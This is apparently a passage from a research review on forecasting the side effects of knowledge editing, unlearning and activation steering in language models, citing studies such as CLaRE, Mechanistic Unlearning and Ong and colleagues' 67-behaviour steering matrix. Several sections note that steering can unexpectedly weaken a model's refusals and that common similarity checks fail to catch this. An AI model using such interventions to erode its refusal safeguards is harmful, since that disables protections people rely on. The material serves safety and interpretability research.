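Huang and colleagues also measured how keys were arranged before editing. Related facts were most likely to update when their keys were moderately close to the edited fact's key. Facts that should have stayed the same were lost more often when their keys were close to the edited fact's key or densely packed. These are correlations across naturally occurring facts, but we would expect the second pattern from the ROME formula.

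### Predicting damage to unrelated facts

*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct forecast of an edit's side effects. Its method, CLaRE, records the activation at the last token of each fact's subject, in one layer of the unedited model. The cosine similarity between two facts' activations predicts how much editing one will disturb the other. CLaRE uses the last layer that causal tracing identifies as important for recalling facts.

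Baser and colleagues compared these predictions with the effects of five editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. They used 1,000 pairs of facts for each model, with one fact in each pair edited. The rank correlation between predicted and actual disturbance was 0.70 to 0.92 for CLaRE and 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. CLaRE was also 2.7 times faster, because it doesn't need gradients.

There are two reasons to expect less useful predictions in practice. Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of observed effects, which tends to raise a correlation. Most randomly chosen pairs might show only small effects that are harder to rank. They also measured how much the model's outputs changed, not whether its answers became wrong. The similarity of the facts' wording would be a stricter comparison than GradSim, and measuring it requires no access to the model.

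CLaRE also can't distinguish between facts about the same subject. The prompts "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle was designed by" have the same tokens up to the end of the name, so the model's activations at that point are identical and the similarity is 1. CLaRE can therefore flag both facts as at risk, but it can't predict which one will change.

Circuits can predict side effects on reasoning too. In *Reforming the Mechanism*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026) identified the circuits that Qwen2.5-3B used for different patterns of logical inference, then fine-tuned the model on one pattern at a time. Accuracy on the other patterns changed more when their circuits were closer to the circuit for the fine-tuned pattern.

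They then trained the model to separate the circuits before editing it. On the easiest problems, accuracy on the other patterns after an edit was 94.3%, compared with 84.9% for the same editing method alone. On the hardest problems, it rose only from 92.3% to 94.4%. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the preparation also included training to preserve the model's existing answers. Without that part of the training, the figure for the easiest problems was 90.1%, so separating the circuits accounts for only part of the gain.

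Similarity between pairs of facts doesn't account for damage that builds up over many edits. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) reports that one pass of ROME edits raised a model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) from 55 to about 8,600, at which point it no longer worked as a language model. One pass with MEMIT, which can insert many facts together, raised it only to 62. Some of ROME's instability came from using keys inconsistently, which a later version called R-ROME corrects. The editing method can therefore matter far more than which facts it edits.

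### Do edits based on mechanisms last longer?

An edit that targets the mechanism behind a fact should be harder to reverse than one that only overrides the answer. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mechanistic Unlearning* on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using facts about which sport an athlete plays. They trained probes on every layer and took a rapid rise in the probes' accuracy as a sign that those layers were looking up the sport. They changed the facts by fine-tuning only the neurons in those layers. For comparison, they fine-tuned components chosen by causal tracing, components chosen at random, all the neurons, or the whole model.

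All the methods trained the models to give the new answer to a standard prompt. On multiple-choice questions, the models with edited lookup layers chose the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the others. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on half of the original facts to see whether the other half would come back. Up to 63% of the forgotten information returned in models edited with causal tracing, compared with about 20% in those with edited lookup layers.

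These results suggest that the kind of localisation researchers use matters. Causal tracing finds components that affect the answer, but some of these may only extract a fact the model has already looked up. However, the retraining test was informative for only one task. On the others, the old answers came back too easily or hardly at all, regardless of which components Guo and colleagues had edited.

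The advantage may also be limited to factual knowledge. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B during fine-tuning. The neuron components stayed fairly stable, but the attention components shifted a lot, even on tasks the model had already mastered. A circuit map made before fine-tuning can therefore be out of date by the end, especially for skills that depend on attention.

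Researchers usually don't know where a model stores a fact, so when an edit works poorly, they can't tell whether they targeted the wrong location or location doesn't matter. *LACUNA* (2026) offers a way to separate these explanations. It uses models in which researchers decide, before training on certain information, which weights will store it.

Edits also have to survive later fine-tuning for other purposes. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts survive less well than facts learned in pre-training, perhaps because an edit is concentrated in one place. Edited facts lasted longer when the later fine-tuning changed layers far from the edited one. A developer who knows where an edit was made can therefore judge whether it is at risk, without knowing where the original fact was.

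## Can the side effects of steering be forecast?

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations, which affects everything the later layers compute, so a direction meant to shorten answers might also make them less careful. Forecasting such side effects means predicting them from the direction and the unsteered model.

### Making a steering direction

The usual method starts with pairs of prompts that differ in one behaviour. If the behaviour is concision, one prompt in each pair might ask for a brief answer and the other for a long one. Researchers record one layer's activation at the last token of each prompt and subtract the second activation from the first. They average these differences over all the pairs and scale the result to length 1.

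Here is an example with two pairs and only two numbers per activation:

| | Brief | Long | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Pair 2 | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, −1) |

The average difference is (2, 0), so the steering direction v is (1, 0). The second number also differed within each pair, but in opposite directions, so it cancelled out. At every token, the developer then computes

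new activation = activation + α × n × v,

where n is the typical length of an activation at that layer and α sets the strength. If α is 0.05 and n is 100, steering adds 5 to the first number. A negative α pushes the model towards longer answers.

### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

Researchers have usually looked for side effects only after steering, and only on a few chosen measures. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured them much more broadly, using a list of 67 behaviours that included empathy, use of analogies and detection of harmful intent. They made a direction for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts, then steered three open models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B).

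For each direction, a model answered each of 96 prompts four times at each of five steering strengths. A separate language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. Ong and colleagues fitted a line to show how each score changed with the strength, and multiplied its slope by the range of strengths at which the text stayed fluent. The results form a matrix with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. The matrix required about 128,000 answers per model.

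Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, but some were much larger. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so the side effects don't come just from disturbing the model.

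The side effects also had a common pattern. About 64% of the variation in each matrix lay along one axis, from elaborate answers with many examples to terse ones. Longer answers alone accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) similarly attributes unintended effects to different behaviours sharing a small part of the activation space. But when Ong and colleagues removed the main pattern, roughly half of the significant effects they had found remained largely unchanged, so a forecast can't rely on that pattern alone.

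### Why similar directions are not enough

Developers often check for side effects by calculating the cosine similarity between two steering directions. If the directions for concision and refusal have a similarity near zero, for example, developers expect steering towards concision not to affect refusal.

The cosine similarity between two steering directions does not depend on their order, but side effects can depend on which behaviour is steered. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering each one significantly affected the other, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity gives the same prediction for both effects, so it must get one of them wrong in these pairs. GradSim and CLaRE, which researchers used to predict the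 side effects of editing, have the same limitation.

This limitation explains only a small part of the failure. If 26% of the pairs have opposite signs, a symmetric measure must predict the wrong sign for one effect in each of those pairs, or 13% of all effects, but it could still get the other 87% right. In practice, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects on behaviours that Ong and colleagues held out, and less than 1% on Gemma-3-12B. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23%, and the best version differed between models.

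The safety check, a direction's similarity to the refusal direction, did no better. It had no positive correlation with the direction's measured effect on refusal, so a low similarity is not good evidence that steering will leave a model's refusals intact.

### Carrying the direction forward

Ong and colleagues' forecast represents the two behaviours differently. The steered behaviour has a direction v, which describes the push. The measured behaviour has a probe r, which detects the behaviour in activations a few layers later. Between the two is a matrix W that estimates how a change at the first layer will look when it reaches the second:

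forecast = (Wv) · r.

W predicts the later activation from the earlier one, and each probe predicts the judge's score for one behaviour. W and the probes were fitted on 1,288–2,039 unsteered answers per model.

Suppose that the direction is v = (1, 0), and that W turns it into Wv = (0.5, −0.8). The probe for the other behaviour is r = (0.6, 0.8). Comparing the original direction with the probe gives

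1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = +0.60,

so the behaviour should increase. The forecast is

0.5 × 0.6 + (−0.8) × 0.8 = −0.34,

so it should decrease. The layers in between have changed the direction enough to reverse the prediction. To forecast the effect the other way round, a developer would use the second behaviour's direction and the first behaviour's probe, so the two forecasts can have different signs.

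*Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) describes an earlier method, a linear map fitted to the measured effects of 50,000 steering vectors. Ong and colleagues' method needs far less data, but it assumes that the relationships between layers when the model processes ordinary text also hold when steering changes the activations.

### How accurate the forecasts were

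Ong and colleagues held out each steering direction in turn and ranked its side effects from the strongest decrease to the strongest increase. They then calculated the rank correlation between the forecast and the measurements:

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Direction compared with probe, without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
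| Full forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Average effect of other directions on each behaviour | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Copying the most similar direction already measured | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Reliability of the measurements | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The full forecast was more accurate than cosine similarity on all three models. Its accuracy was still far below the reliability of the measurements, so noise in the judge's scores doesn't explain most of the missing accuracy. These results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that probes could detect well in ordinary text. On all 67 behaviours, the correlations were between 0.22 and 0.30.

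One setting in the forecast, which controls how strongly the fitting procedure simplifies W, came from the measured side effects of the other directions. A developer with a new model wouldn't have those measurements. With a fixed setting, the correlations were 0.27, 0.33 and 0.35, and on Gemma-3-12B the forecast did worse than comparing the direction with the probe directly.

For a safety check, the sign of a side effect may matter more than the full ranking. Among the tenth of side effects it predicted to be strongest, the full forecast got 68–78% of the signs right, while always guessing the more common sign would have scored 50–58%. Cosine similarity got 66–75% right on its own strongest predictions, and the difference from the full forecast was too small to distinguish from chance. The clearest advantage of the full forecast is therefore in ranking a direction's side effects. The full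 forecast also works for behaviours that have no working steering direction.

The strongest tenth of the predictions included only 18–23% of the effects that were actually in the strongest tenth, and the predicted sign was right for at least 90% of those. A developer who checked half of the predictions instead of a tenth would find 62–69% of the strongest effects, and the predicted sign would be right for 85–88% of them.

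### Where simpler methods did better

The forecast was worse at finding large effects than a simple average of how much other steering directions had changed each behaviour. Some behaviours change a lot whatever the direction, and the choice of behaviour alone explained 34–49% of the variation in effect size. If a developer had time to check five behaviours for each new direction, choosing the five that other directions had changed most would find between two and three effects from the strongest tenth, while choosing five with the forecast would find only one or two.

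Copying the measurements of a neighbouring direction was also better at predicting the whole profile. This method assumes that a new direction will have the same side effects as the most similar direction researchers have already tested. It uses cosine similarity only to choose that direction.

Both methods require measuring side effects, which the forecast is meant to avoid. A developer who often steers the same model could reasonably measure a set of directions once and reuse the results. The forecast would still be useful, because adding it to the copied profiles improved the predictions on all three models. On Gemma-3-12B, the correlation rose from 0.52 to 0.55.

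The probes seem to be the main source of error. When Ong and colleagues steered the models and gave the probes the actual change in activations instead of Wv, the correlations were only 0.33, 0.45 and 0.34. Refitting the probes to the measured side effects of other directions raised the correlations to between 0.65 and 0.70. The later activations evidently contain much more information about side effects than probes trained on ordinary text can extract.

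The measurements depend on a language model's judgement. A second judge agreed closely with the first, but when one of the researchers scored answers for 15 important behaviours, their scores matched the judge's closely enough to meet the study's standard on only four. The forecast may therefore predict the judge's scores better than it would predict a person's.

### Does steering have its intended effect?

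Ong and colleagues forecast side effects only for directions that had already produced their intended effect. They had to steer each model to find out which ones did, and 15 to 20 of the 67 directions failed. A complete forecast would also predict the intended effect.

Early studies found steering unreliable. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested it on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour. They defined steerability as the slope of a line showing how the model's preference for the target answer changes with steering strength. A positive slope means steering works as intended. On several sets, steering moved the model away from the target answer on almost half of the questions. Part of the variation depended on whether the target answer was labelled A or B, even though the two labels were equally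 common in the data used to make the steering direction.

Steerability was similar in the two models tested, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, with a rank correlation of 0.77 across the question sets. Testing whether a behaviour can be steered in one model is therefore a fairly good way to predict whether it can be steered in another, and it requires no theory of what happens inside. Predictions from internal measurements should be compared with this baseline.

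Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the pairs used to compute the steering direction. In the example above, the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1) each have a cosine similarity of 0.89 with their average, which is the steering direction. If the differences had been (2, 6) and (2, −6), the average would still be (2, 0), but the similarity would be only 0.32, so the same direction would describe neither pair well.

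In tests of Llama-2-7B on 36 question sets, steering worked better when the activation differences between the two kinds of answer agreed more closely, and when the two sets of activations overlapped less along the steering direction. Steering shifted answers the wrong way on about a third of all questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% between sets. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, argues that steering fails when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

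Braun and colleagues also used different kinds of prompts to make several directions for the same behaviour. Some had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 to each other, yet they worked about equally well. This is more evidence that dissimilar directions can have related effects.

*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found that steering at standard strengths failed to change the model's preference on about a quarter of prompts. Steering at very high strengths almost always changed it, but often made the model's text incoherent or off-topic.

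### Later tests of the intended effect

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six models and 38 question sets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

(distance between the two average activations)² / (total variance within the two groups).

If the averages are 2 apart and the variances add up to 1, the ratio is 4. If the variances add up to 16, the ratio is 0.25, and the two groups overlap much more. Bhattarai and Alhanai found that the ratio's correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 in each model, and 0.74 overall after they controlled for differences between question sets or between layers. A developer can calculate the ratio before any steering, from the same activations that produce the direction. Their tests covered only multiple-choice answers, though, and they didn't check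 whether the steered models still wrote well.

The evidence from open-ended text is less encouraging. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and found almost no correlation (−0.045) between how far apart the two groups were and how well steering worked. The studies don't necessarily conflict, because Bas and Novak didn't divide the separation by the variation within each group. They also scored how strongly the steered answers showed a trait, not how much steering had increased it, so a trait the model already showed could score highly. It is unclear whether the signal-to-noise ratio would predict success in ordinary conversation.

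The type of behaviour did matter in the experiment. On a scale from 0 to 100, steering scored 90.8 for personality traits, slightly above the 87.9 the same model scored when simply told to adopt the trait. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. A steering direction may strengthen a general tendency without supplying the facts that a good imitation needs. Anyone can roughly predict this difference from a description of the behaviour.

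A test on simpler tasks gave the strongest correlations. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied the model's readout to the activations in earlier layers and counted how often the correct answer was already the most likely token. Across 24 closely matched groups of questions and five models, this accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering. This accuracy also helped to choose which layer to steer. Steering in the middle layer, a common default, had no effect on factual questions in Gemma-2-2B, but steering in a late layer worked.

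The answers were all single tokens, and Billa measured success by the probability of the target token, so the predictor and the outcome are closely related. On groups of questions that differed more in format and number of answers, the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant. The model's own accuracy might also be a good predictor, because the readout rarely found the right answer in earlier layers when the model answered wrongly. Billa did find some evidence about side effects, in that steering changed the target answer more for each unit of disturbance on 50 unrelated prompts where the readout was more accurate.

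### When an easy direction may be a risky one

Steering directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, which gives each of its features a direction. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured the smallest strength at which each feature raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features with many close neighbours tended to need less strength. The rank correlation was as strong as −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B, but no stronger than −0.27 in Llama 3.1 8B, and it disappeared in the deepest layer tested in Gemma-2-2B.

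Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing along one direction also pushes along its neighbours. This helps if the neighbours promote the same behaviour, but it could also cause side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) models this with a linear approximation, in which a small push changes every other feature in proportion to how sensitive that feature is to the direction. If both arguments are right, the features that are easiest to steer may also disturb the most other behaviours. Khan and colleagues left side effects for later work, so their results can't show whether this is true.

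Another approach is to choose a steering change that does less damage. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) fixes how closely the new activation must match the target direction, then finds the activation that meets this requirement with the smallest expected squared change along other meaningful directions. This limits the average damage, but one important behaviour could still change a lot.

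### Predicting the result from the first few tokens

A developer can also start steering and stop if it seems to be going wrong. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, collected 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts such as using emojis or asking a clarifying question. A language model sorted the answers by whether steering was too weak, succeeded, or was so strong that the answer no longer made sense. Steering succeeded in only 11–23% of answers, depending on the model and method, although these averages include many strengths that were clearly too low or too high.

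Fan and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the outcome of steering from at most the first six tokens. It compares the steered activations with the unsteered model's activations on the same text, so any difference comes from the steering. On concepts outside its training data, it scored about 0.7 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. It correctly classified at least 87% of the answers where steering was too strong, but it often misclassified successful steering as too weak.

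The classifier detects the effects of steering after it has begun, but early enough to be useful. Fan and colleagues used it to choose which steering strengths to try in full, and achieved about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating about 11% as many tokens. The classifier tests for the intended concept and a coherent answer, so it wouldn't detect whether the same steering also made the model less likely to refuse a harmful request.
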